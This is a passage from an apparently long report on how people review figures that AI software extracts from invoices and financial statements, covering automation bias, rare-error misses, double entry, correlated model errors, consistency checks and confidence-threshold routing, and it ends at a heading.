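A suggested number can also act as an anchor, pulling people's own estimates towards it. A pathologist who would have said 20% might say 30% after seeing a suggestion of 40%. Anchoring needs a range of plausible answers, so it applies more to patent values and accounting estimates than to printed figures, where a reviewer wouldn't settle on a number between the printed one and the suggested one.

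With printed figures, a machine's suggestion may affect where the reviewer looks. Macnamara warns that researchers may prioritize passages that an AI has highlighted. If accounting software highlights last year's revenue instead of this year's, a reviewer may confirm that the number is 4,530 without noticing that the heading above it is for last year.

People also learn to trust a system that has been right before. This is often reasonable, because a clerk who accepts every figure from software that gets 99 out of 100 right will rarely be wrong. But trust based on easy documents can carry over to hard ones, and the clerk may be unable to tell them apart. Trust can also come from general attitudes toward AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who liked AI more caught fewer errors.

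Telling reviewers that they are responsible for the result may not be enough to counter this trust. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm, possibly because following it seemed safer. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect how strong and persistent automation bias is, so the effect of accountability may depend on what people have to answer for.

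### What happens when errors become rare?

Better software gives reviewers fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a laboratory task similar to looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

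One kind of target can be rare even when there are many others to find. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, says that players gave less attention to the items they seldom saw. Invoice reviewers who regularly correct misread digits might similarly stop looking for scale errors, which could be rarer and far more expensive.

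These misses have several possible causes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute them mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a change in how much evidence people need before they report a target. Someone who expects no errors needs stronger evidence before reporting one.

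*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people labelling data for AI systems missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms, as we would expect if they needed stronger evidence to report a target. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, they missed more than half of the targets. Asking more people to label each item did not help there, because most of them made the same mistake.

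None of these visual-search studies involved checking a suggested figure against a document. A searcher doesn't know where a target might be, or whether there is one, while a reviewer can go straight to a particular cell. Reviewers who actually compare the digits may therefore catch a rare slip as easily as a common one. Their results apply more directly to people who skim a screen of figures for anything that looks wrong.

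But if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, the improvement will help less than expected and could even increase the number of errors that remain. This invented example assumes such a decline and uses batches of 10,000 figures.

| Errors by the software | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| 250 | 50% | 125 | 125 |
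| 80 | 30% | 24 | 56 |

The software now makes 250 errors instead of 500, but the company ends up with more wrong figures because reviewers miss half of the errors, up from less than a quarter. When the software makes half as many errors, more will remain after review if the share that reviewers miss more than doubles.

Reviewers' carelessness can't wipe out the gain from new software if the software alone makes fewer errors than remained after reviewers checked the old software's output. If the new software made 80 errors, for example, the company would have fewer wrong figures than the original 100 even if its reviewers caught none.

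But catching each error costs much more when the software makes fewer of them. At 50 cents a figure, checking the batch costs $5,000. That works out to $12.50 per caught error when the software makes 500 errors. When it makes 80, the cost is about $208 per caught error, far more than the $20 it cost to fix a visible slip in the earlier example.

Fewer false alarms would partly make up for this. If reviewers expected figures to be correct and wrongly changed 0.2% of the correct ones instead of 2%, they would add about 20 errors to the batch with 80 software errors, rather than 198. A company that rewards people for finding errors in very clean data could lose this benefit, because Klein's participants questioned more correct values under those conditions.

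Some evidence suggests that better AI can lead to worse final results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Dell'Acqua (2022) found recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated job applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. Evaluating an applicant is a judgement, and no comparable experiment has shown this effect for extracted figures.

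### When people reject good suggestions

People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid relying on an algorithm even when it outperforms people. Macnamara lists several reasons, including that people can usually explain and take responsibility for their decisions, while most algorithms can't. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a finding that people penalised a machine expert more than a human one for the same error rate.

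In some experiments, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often.

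Experts who rated teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) were similarly reluctant to change their minds. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI's output was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error, a small difference even though they often recognised the errors, especially large ones.

These participants already had their own answer when they saw the machine's, and people may defend their own answer no matter who or what disagrees with it. In the mammogram study, radiologists saw the suggestion with the image and followed it far more often. Suggest-then-confirm resembles the mammogram study, so its reviewers are probably more likely to accept wrong suggestions than to reject correct ones.

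People who don't see a machine's answer beforehand may still fail to use good advice, though. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, the half with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access may have distrusted its answers or not asked it the right questions.

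Automation bias also seems weaker when experts do familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four of the latter, experts worked on tasks from their own field. Many of the others used crowdworkers who knew little about the task and had a reason to finish quickly. An accountant checking familiar accounts may therefore do better than the participants in many experiments, but a clerk with 300 invoices to clear by Friday also has a reason to finish quickly.

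One trial in ordinary medical practice found no sign that doctors were copying an AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report on the patient from the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors were not copying the reports wholesale, but the comparison would not easily detect a doctor who accepted one wrong detail in an otherwise independent note.

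In Gartlehner and colleagues' medical comparison, the closest evidence on reading figures, AI extraction with a human check was at least as accurate as extraction by people alone. The reviewers may still have been less careful, with the model's accuracy making up for it.

Macnamara proposes an experiment that would test this more directly. Skilled researchers would extract data from studies either without AI or with AI in a randomly assigned role: assistant, independent second reader or judge. They would record how long they took, how they searched and where they found each value. She expects people to defer less to an AI presented as an assistant than as a judge, even if both supply the same figures.

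## Which ways of asking for confirmation catch more errors?

A reviewer who reads a figure from the source before seeing the software's suggestion cannot copy the software's mistake. Research on data entry strongly supports this method, although the people studied were typing from paper forms, not checking AI-extracted figures.

### Checking a figure or entering it again

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of copying data from paper into a computer. One group typed everything once. Another typed it once and then compared each entry with the paper (visual checking). The third typed everything twice, and the computer flagged entries that didn't match (double entry). Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking.

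Preliminary results from this research also give the time each method took.

| Method | Average errors per student | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Typed once | 11.59 | 30.6 minutes |
| Typed once, then checked by eye | 10.21 | 37.2 minutes |
| Typed twice | 0.38 | 48.1 minutes |

Each student had about 1,260 entries to make. Double entry took 11 minutes longer than visual checking and prevented nearly ten more errors, so preventing each additional error took about 67 seconds, which costs 74 cents at $40 an hour. But most entries were single letters or digits. An amount in a set of accounts takes longer to find and type, so the cost would be higher in financial work.

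In that experiment, the people who checked by eye had typed the data themselves, whereas an invoice reviewer checks someone else's work. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) came closer to the reviewer's situation in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*. They filled in a spreadsheet, planted errors and asked 38 students to correct it against the paper forms. Out of 680 entries, students who retyped the data left an average of 0.47 errors, and those who compared by eye left 12.42. A few students checked the screen while someone read the forms aloud, and they left an average of 1.14. Johnson and colleagues don't report how many errors they planted, so detection rates can't be calculated.

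Double entry can fail when someone has to settle a mismatch. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) gave 412 students a similar task, and double entry was again the most accurate method. Whenever students using it made an error, they had made the two entries match, sometimes by introducing a new mistake. Suppose the software wrongly suggests revenue of 4,530 and a clerk types the correct figure, 4,812. If the clerk assumes a typing error and changes the second entry to 4,530, the software's error remains. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. For AI-extracted figures, hiding which value came from the software may also help.

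Professionals seem to gain less from double entry than students do. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled results from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% for data typed once and 0.14% for data typed twice, a much smaller improvement than in the student experiments. The comparison is rough because the two rates come largely from different studies, and differences in how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

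The same review found a much higher error rate, 6.57%, when people extracted information from medical records. They had to find the right entry and interpret it, as a credit analyst does with a company's accounts. Typing errors probably account for a small share of the mistakes in such work, so a second person should find the figure again in the original document. Retyping a value from the first person's form would preserve any mistake about the year or the definition.

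*Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases* (Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin, 2008) provides some evidence that double entry can expose both typing mistakes and misinterpretations of the original documents. The method found both kinds of error in databases at one medical centre, where error rates ranged from 2.3% to 26.9%.

Catching more errors doesn't always change the conclusion drawn from the data. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced the number of errors in four drug trials but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how well the drug appeared to work. A trial averages over many patients, so one wrong entry matters little. But a lender may base a decision on a single revenue figure, and an error in that figure could reverse the decision.

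Retyping every figure would give up much of the time that AI extraction saves. In Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system, manual processing takes about 75 seconds longer than reviewing a flagged document, which costs an extra 83 cents at $40 an hour. A company could limit the extra work by asking for independent entry only where an error would be expensive, such as an invoice total or the revenue in a loan application. That seems sensible given the evidence, but none of these experiments tested it on AI-extracted figures.

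### When two readings contain the same error

Comparing two readings exposes an error unless both contain the same wrong value. Suppose the software gets 5% of figures wrong. If a second reading repeats 2% of those errors, one figure in 1,000 has an undetected error. If it repeats half of them, one figure in 40 does.

Two people who independently misread 4,812 will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Two readers are more likely to make the same mistake by taking last year's 4,530, because that number is on the page and a confusing layout could mislead them both. Independent readings should therefore protect better against visible slips than against interpretation errors, which caused almost all the loss in the earlier batch of 10,000 figures.

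AI models often make the same mistakes, so a second model can provide another reading in seconds but may repeat the first one's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to nearly all the questions that both got wrong.

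A majority vote among models can miss errors because models often make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company using several models should therefore send disagreements to a person who can look at the source, because taking the most common answer will sometimes discard the only correct one.

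How often two models give the same wrong answer varies greatly from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at pairs of models answering difficult science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs.

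Suppose two models each get 500 out of 10,000 figures wrong, and whenever both get the same figure wrong, they give the same wrong value.

| Share of cases with the same wrong answer | Errors that no comparison reveals | Disagreements for a person to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 21 | 959 |
| 46.5% | 317 | 365 |

The more similar pair would be more pleasant to work with because it raises fewer than half as many queries, but it would also leave 15 times as many errors undetected.

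These studies did not test extracting financial amounts, and some of them used multiple-choice questions. With four options, two models that both guess wrong will choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. An amount can be wrong in many more ways, so accidental agreement should be rarer. Models could still agree often on a figure from the wrong column or with the wrong unit. A company can measure this by running both models on documents whose correct figures it already knows. It could also give one model the page image and the other the converted text, since the two versions may cause different mistakes.

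### Does a second approver help?

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. If each catches 70% of errors independently, together they miss 9%, compared with 30% for one person. But each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. If each then catches fewer than about 45% of errors, the two together miss more than one careful person would.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied this kind of reliance in *Lean back or lean in?*, an experiment where 42 people looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others saw which defects a robot had already marked. Later in the task, the people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the defects the robot had missed, and those working with it found 3.3. The two groups spent similar amounts of time and searched similar areas of the boards. The people with the robot may have paid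 less attention as they looked, which a record of their time or mouse movements would not show.

Adding a second person may not catch more errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews in a flight simulation. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions.

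Second checks are also often less independent than the rules suggest. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. One nurse usually told the other what to expect before the second check, and truly independent checks were rare. Following the double-checking rule was not clearly linked to fewer errors. An approver is in much the same position as the second nurse when an invoice arrives with the amount filled in and a colleague's initials beside it.

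A second approval can miss even a very large error, as happened at Citigroup in April 2024 in a case that did not involve AI. The bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that one employee entered the payment and a second, assigned to check it, approved it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. Citigroup reversed the credit, and no money left the bank.

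Two people can miss even an error of this size, which should look absurd. But one case can't show how often second approvers fail, because newspapers don't report the routine mistakes that approvers catch.

The evidence suggests giving the second person a separate task. One employee could confirm the suggested amount, and another could enter the amount from the source without seeing the suggestion or the first employee's answer. This would take longer than a second click, but the two answers would be more independent. The second person could instead check something else, such as whether the supplier's bank details have changed.

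### What happens when a form is already filled in?

The Citigroup case also involved a pre-filled field. The Financial Times reported that the employee used a backup screen where the amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete. Leaving them in place led to an enormous error.

Tax authorities use pre-filled forms on a much larger scale. They enter information from employers and banks and ask taxpayers to correct any errors. In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) tested how wrong entries affected real taxpayers. When the pre-filled values were too low, people reported less of what they owed.

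That experiment probably overstates how often people overlook a wrong value, because a taxpayer can gain by leaving an error in place and may do so deliberately. An invoice clerk usually has no such motive. But taxpayers often know roughly what they earned, while a clerk may have no idea what an invoice should come to. The comparison is most useful as a warning that when an organisation fills in a value for someone else to correct, a person who leaves it alone may feel less responsible for it than one who typed it.

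### What should the reviewer see?

Showing the relevant part of the document beside the figure reduces the work of checking and has some experimental support from other tasks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer questions with the help of a language model. People relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources, but explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong.

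To check an extracted figure, the reviewer needs to see its row label, column heading and unit, even if the unit is on an earlier page. An image cropped tightly around "4,530" proves that the digits are on the page, but hides the heading that shows they are for last year. The software could show the figure and these details together in one image, with a link to the full document. Preparing the image takes none of the reviewer's time, and it could save a search through a long report. But if the software has chosen the wrong table, a clear picture of that table may make the mistake more convincing. No experiment described here varied the amount of surrounding context for financial figures.

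An explanation can help if it makes the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) and concluded that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, and are useful mainly when they let someone verify the answer.

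Reviewers can easily verify explanations such as "Multiplied by 1,000 because the heading on page 12 says 'in thousands'" or "$1,712,000 is revenue minus costs". A statement that the figure "appears consistent with the company's financial position" gives them nothing to look up, and may only make the suggestion sound more reliable. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they saw the model's reasoning step by step, which suggests that longer explanations can help experts. But reading an explanation for every field would take time, and a short pointer to the right heading may be enough for a number printed on the page.

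Another common suggestion is to show the unit, period and definition as separate items. Instead of confirming "Revenue: 4,812", the reviewer would confirm that the figure is revenue, that it is for this year, and that it is in thousands of dollars. This should make it harder to approve the number just because the digits match. The emissions experiment offers some indirect support. Its question named the year and the scope, and participants caught most of the figures with the wrong year or scope. They did much worse with the definition rules, even though these were also on the screen. Displaying a definition may therefore not be enough, and a specific question such as "Does this include dividends declared but not yet paid?" could work better.

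There is no direct test of this on financial figures. If three extra questions per figure take three seconds each, they add 25 hours to a batch of 10,000 figures, or $1,000 at $40 an hour. In the earlier invented batch, raising the detection rate for interpretation errors by one percentage point saves $1,500, so even a slight improvement would cover the cost of the questions. That cost could be lower, because a whole table usually has one unit, which the reviewer needs to confirm only once.

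Reviewers may tick four boxes as automatically as they ticked one. Asking them to choose the unit from a list with nothing preselected would require an actual answer, and would give the software a second reading of the unit to compare with its own.

### Asking for an answer before showing the suggestion

Some systems hide the AI's answer until the person has given one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two milder versions, in which people had to wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. The 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A finance department that chooses review software by staff preference could therefore end up with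 the version that catches the fewest errors.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found that wrong AI support did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty, a far more subjective task than reading a number.

Answering first doesn't completely remove the machine's influence. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* answered first and still sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Financial reviewers have an advantage over them because they can usually resolve a difference between their figure and the software's by looking at the page again. The software can also require them to point to the cell that supports their final answer.

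This arrangement is close to double entry, with the AI supplying one of the two entries. It also takes about as long, so it is hard to justify for every field. Asking for the reviewer's own reading on a random selection of figures would take less time. It would show how often the reviewer's reading differs from the software's when the two are made independently. Reviewers might also stay more attentive if they didn't know which fields would be blank, but this is a guess, since none of the experiments tested occasional blank fields.

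### How easy should it be to accept?

Review software often lets someone accept a whole invoice with one click. If the invoice has 20 fields, the log may then show 20 confirmations, even if the reviewer looked at only two fields. Requiring a separate click for each field, at two seconds a click, would add perhaps 40 seconds and nearly double the 45-second review in Gosmar and Zenezini's system. It might catch few additional errors, because people can click through 20 boxes without reading them.

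A compromise is to keep the single click for fields where a mistake would do little harm, and ask for separate confirmation of the few that determine how much money moves or what a lender decides. The software should also record the two kinds of acceptance differently, so nobody later mistakes a bulk approval for 20 individual checks. These recommendations are mainly common sense. No experiment seems to have compared bulk and separate acceptance of extracted financial figures.

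The evidence is better on how the effort of correcting a figure affects what people accept. In the emissions experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant typing the right value. A form that requires one click to accept a figure, but a search, some typing and an explanation to correct it, therefore makes it easier to accept a wrong figure than to fix it.

One way to reduce the difference is to let the reviewer click the right number on the page and have the software copy it into the field. Another is to add a button for "this looks wrong, but I don't know the answer", which passes the figure to a colleague. The button would suit a junior clerk who is unsure how the company defines an item, but if clerks use it for every difficult figure, the colleague will have a long queue.

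Software could also require the same action for accepting a figure as for correcting it. The reviewer would see the field's name but not the suggested value, and click the cell containing the answer. The software would accept the figure if the click matched its own choice, and otherwise show both for comparison. Clicking a cell should take less time than typing an amount, and it still requires the reviewer to find the right row and column. A click alone would not reveal a wrong unit, so the reviewer would need to choose the unit separately. This design applies the lesson of double entry with less effort, but it needs testing to show how much accuracy it gives up.

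### Planting errors and giving feedback

A company can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by planting wrong figures whose correct values it knows. Its ordinary records don't show this. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and the system gives an alert if the screener misses one.

Planting errors can measure how many a reviewer catches, but a useful estimate requires quite a few of them. If a reviewer catches 35 out of 50, the detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At 45 seconds each, those 50 checks take about 38 minutes. A separate estimate for interpretation errors would need another 50 of that kind. Planting only swapped digits would be easier, but a reviewer could score well on those and still miss most wrong units.

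Short practice exercises may keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave people short periods of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right. This helped them keep finding targets when these became rare again and the feedback stopped. Reviewers could do a similar five-minute exercise at the start of a session, with several typical errors and immediate corrections.

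Mixing planted errors into the real work has a similar aim. If a batch of 10,000 figures contains 80 errors, adding 120 planted ones means the reviewer encounters an error about once in 50 figures instead of once in 125. The software must remove the planted errors before any figures reach the accounts.

Feedback should cover correct figures the reviewer rejected as well as errors they missed. Punishing reviewers for every test error they miss could make them question more correct figures, as the prize for finding rare errors did in Klein's experiment. It might also teach them to recognise the tests. Test errors copied from the software's past mistakes would be harder to recognise as tests and more useful as practice, but there is little evidence on how well any of this works with financial figures.

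### How long should a reviewer work without a break?

Long sessions can make rare events even easier to miss. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

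Reviewing invoices is less monotonous than watching the pointer in Mackworth's task, because each document is different and the reviewer controls the pace. A 20-minute limit may therefore be too strict, especially if the reviewer has to find figures and type them. The limit seems more relevant to someone who clicks "accept" on hundreds of similar figures, which is much more like Mackworth's task.

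Switching to other work loses little time if the reviewer already has calls to make or payments to chase. A ten-minute rest after every 20 minutes of review would take up a third of the working time. Before scheduling such rests, a company could spread planted errors evenly through a session and check whether its reviewers catch fewer in the second hour than in the first.

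## Which figures should be sent to a person, and what can software check first?

Automatic checks cost almost nothing, so a company can run them on every figure and send a person only those that fail or look doubtful. How safe this is depends on whether the checks can catch the expensive errors and how many errors remain in the figures nobody reviews.

### What can consistency checks detect?

Many financial documents contain figures that have to agree with each other, and Lonkar lists several examples. An invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. Each balance on a bank statement should equal the previous balance plus money received, minus money paid out, after any adjustments. In company accounts, net income appears on both the income statement and the cash flow statement, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement should match the balance sheet.

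In the example accounts, revenue of 4,812 minus costs of 3,100 gives the printed gross profit of 1,712. If the software misreads revenue as 4,821, the subtraction gives 1,721 and the check fails. It also fails if the software takes only the revenue from last year's column, because 4,530 minus 3,100 is 1,430. But if the software takes all three figures from last year's column, the check passes, because 4,530 minus 2,950 is 1,580. It also passes if the software reads every figure as single dollars, because all three are wrong by the same factor.

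A company needs other checks for those two errors.

| Check | Revenue misread as 4,821 | All figures from last year's column | All figures read as single dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus costs equals gross profit | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Column heading matches the period requested | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stored value equals the digits read times the stated unit | Passes | Passes | Fails |
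| Revenue has changed since last year's filing, but by less than 50% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Revenue is between $100,000 and $1 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The heading and unit checks work only if the software stores the words it found on the page. If it fills in "this year" because the field is for this year's figure, the period will always match. If it finds no unit, the figure should go to a person, because assuming single dollars causes the unit error.

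Comparing revenue with last year's filing detects both errors, but only if last year's figure is correct. If the software misread the unit in both years, the figures will look consistent. The range check is even weaker. If a company prints revenue of $480 million as 480,000 in thousands and the software misses the unit, it will record $480,000, which is within the permitted range.

Sum checks need a tolerance of a unit or two in the last digit, because companies round the figures they print. The software must also read every figure in the sum from the page. If it calculated gross profit itself, a misread revenue of 4,821 would produce a gross profit of 1,721, and the check would pass. When a check fails, it doesn't show which figure is wrong, so the reviewer should see all of them beside the page. Lonkar adds that the document itself may be inconsistent, in which case the software has made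 no error.

### How many errors do fixed rules find?

In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) tested software checks on the annual accounts of 43 large American companies. Panda made copies of the accounts, changed one figure in each copy, usually by 0.5% to 20%, and ran a program that tested 15 accounting relationships. The program found 52.8% of the 1,942 errors. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered accounts, partly because Panda had chosen relationships that held exactly in them.

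| Type of error | Number | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on different statements disagree | 738 | 100% |
| Lines don't add up to a total | 516 | 31.0% |
| Figures for different years don't fit together | 516 | 14.2% |
| A single figure changed, to test the effect of size | 172 | 32.0% |

Whether the program found an error depended mainly on whether one of the 15 rules covered the figure Panda had changed. With the strictest tolerance, even a 0.5% change to a covered figure broke a rule, but the program missed a 20% change to a figure that no rule covered. It therefore found small and large errors at about the same rate. Size mattered only when Panda loosened the tolerance. Allowing differences of up to 1% reduced the share of errors found to 38.6%, and allowing 5% reduced it to 21.5%.

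With extra rules, 30 in all, the program found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. One of the extra rules assumed that capital expenditure was all the cash a company spent on investing. Companies also buy and sell other businesses, so this rule could be off by more than 1,000% on correct accounts.

The 52.8% depends heavily on the mix of errors, because well over a third were of the type the rules always found. Panda's errors were random changes to single figures, which resemble misread digits more than misread units or columns. In *Show Your Work*, 57% of the confident errors had the wrong scale or unit. If a model misreads the unit for all three statements, the statements will still agree with each other. Fixed rules of this kind may therefore find a smaller share of real extraction errors.

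In long documents, though, printed totals can save a lot of searching. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract tables from 1,054 pages of budget documents published by the Indian state of Karnataka. They had no correct dataset to compare the results with, so they used the totals in the documents as checks. The detailed entries added up to the printed total in 1,304 of 1,634 checks (80%). Totals that appeared in two different tables matched in 648 of 677 (96%). Overall, 84% of the checks passed.

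The share of correct figures could be higher than 84%, because one wrong entry can make a sum fail its check even if the other 20 entries are correct. It could also be lower in places the checks didn't cover. The checks were mainly useful for locating errors. For example, the system reported that a total on page 3 didn't match its entries in two of four columns. Investigating the 359 failed checks would be much easier for a person than reading 1,054 pages.

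Aggarwal and colleagues hope to automate the process further by repeating the extraction until the checks pass. This could fix many simple mistakes, but a language model might also produce a number that makes the sum work instead of the one on the page. Accepting a new value only if its digits appear in the document would be a sensible precaution.

### Can a language model do the checking?

A language model could find errors that a fixed program misses, because it may have learned accounting relationships that nobody has written down as rules. Panda gave 14 models a checklist and asked them to examine 43 unaltered sets of accounts and 62 with an error. Nine models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered sets. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 105 sets. They caught every error, but a reviewer would still have had to examine every set.

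The models' arithmetic was usually right. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the figures did differ, but not because of an error. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts in the test left out Cisco's other current assets. The checklist probably encouraged this mistake, because it listed sums without warning that some lines might be missing. Panda has written a prompt with such a warning but has not yet compared the models using it.

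Claude Sonnet 4 did far better, finding all 62 errors with no false alarms. Part of its success came from an unrealistic clue. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. This is good for a first check, but with only 43 unaltered sets of accounts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every set of accounts in the original test, including the unaltered ones, so a company that uses a model as a checker should retest it after each update.

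Models also tend to report errors that aren't there when they review written documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, such as research reports and contracts. The errors included impossible dates, misused terms and growth rates that contradicted a table. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. On errors that required reasoning, GPT-4o found more than people did (57% compared with 44%), but only 28% of its reports were correct, compared with 85% of people's.

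At that rate, someone would have to look at about three and a half reports to find one real error. If each took 45 seconds, finding that error would cost less than $2, so an over-sensitive model could still be useful where errors are expensive. But this evidence has clear limits for extracted figures, because the researchers left out balance sheets and income statements and ran the GPT models in May 2025. They also used GPT-4o to write the errors, which may have made them easier for that model to find.

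### How does routing by confidence score work?

A company that accepts figures above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person needs to know what share of figures the software accepts and how many of those are wrong. Raising the threshold never increases the share accepted. It usually lowers the error rate among accepted figures, but Lonkar points out that this isn't guaranteed, because the confidence scores may not track errors well.

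In the earlier invented batch of 10,000 figures with 300 errors, suppose 7,000 figures score above the threshold and 60 of them are wrong. Reviewers check only the other 3,000, which contain 240 errors, and catch 75% of those, leaving 60. The batch ends up with 120 wrong figures, compared with 75 if people had reviewed everything and caught the same share.

At 50 cents a check, routing saves $3,500 but lets through 45 more errors, so it is worthwhile if those errors cost less than about $78 each on average. If all 45 are visible slips at $20 each, they cost $900, well below the savings, but a single interpretation error that costs $5,000 would exceed them. Reviewers might catch more than 75% of the errors they see, though, because 8% of the figures sent to them would be wrong instead of 3%, and people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common.

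A threshold is of little use until someone has tested it. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims with a default threshold of 0.7, a typical starting point, and recommends regularly comparing the prototype's output with samples prepared by experts. Without that comparison, a company can't tell whether figures that score 0.7 are right 70% of the time or 95%.

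The best threshold also depends on how accurately people handle the figures sent to them, since figures that are hard for software may also be hard for people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment designed to measure this on a different task, in which 475 people rated 1,918 examples without help. The researchers could then calculate the accuracy of any threshold by using the AI's ratings for examples above it and the people's ratings for examples below it. A company could do the same by having staff enter a few hundred figures from the source without seeing the software's suggestions.

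Scores can be well calibrated overall and still be misleading for one field. Suppose 1,000 figures all have a score of 0.95. Of these, 800 are invoice numbers, and 792 are right. The other 200 are dividends, and only 158 are right. In total, 950 are right, which matches the score, but about a fifth of the dividends are wrong. The company should check calibration separately for each important field. It should also set a higher threshold where errors cost more, as the cost formula for review implies.

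### Why do confident errors escape?

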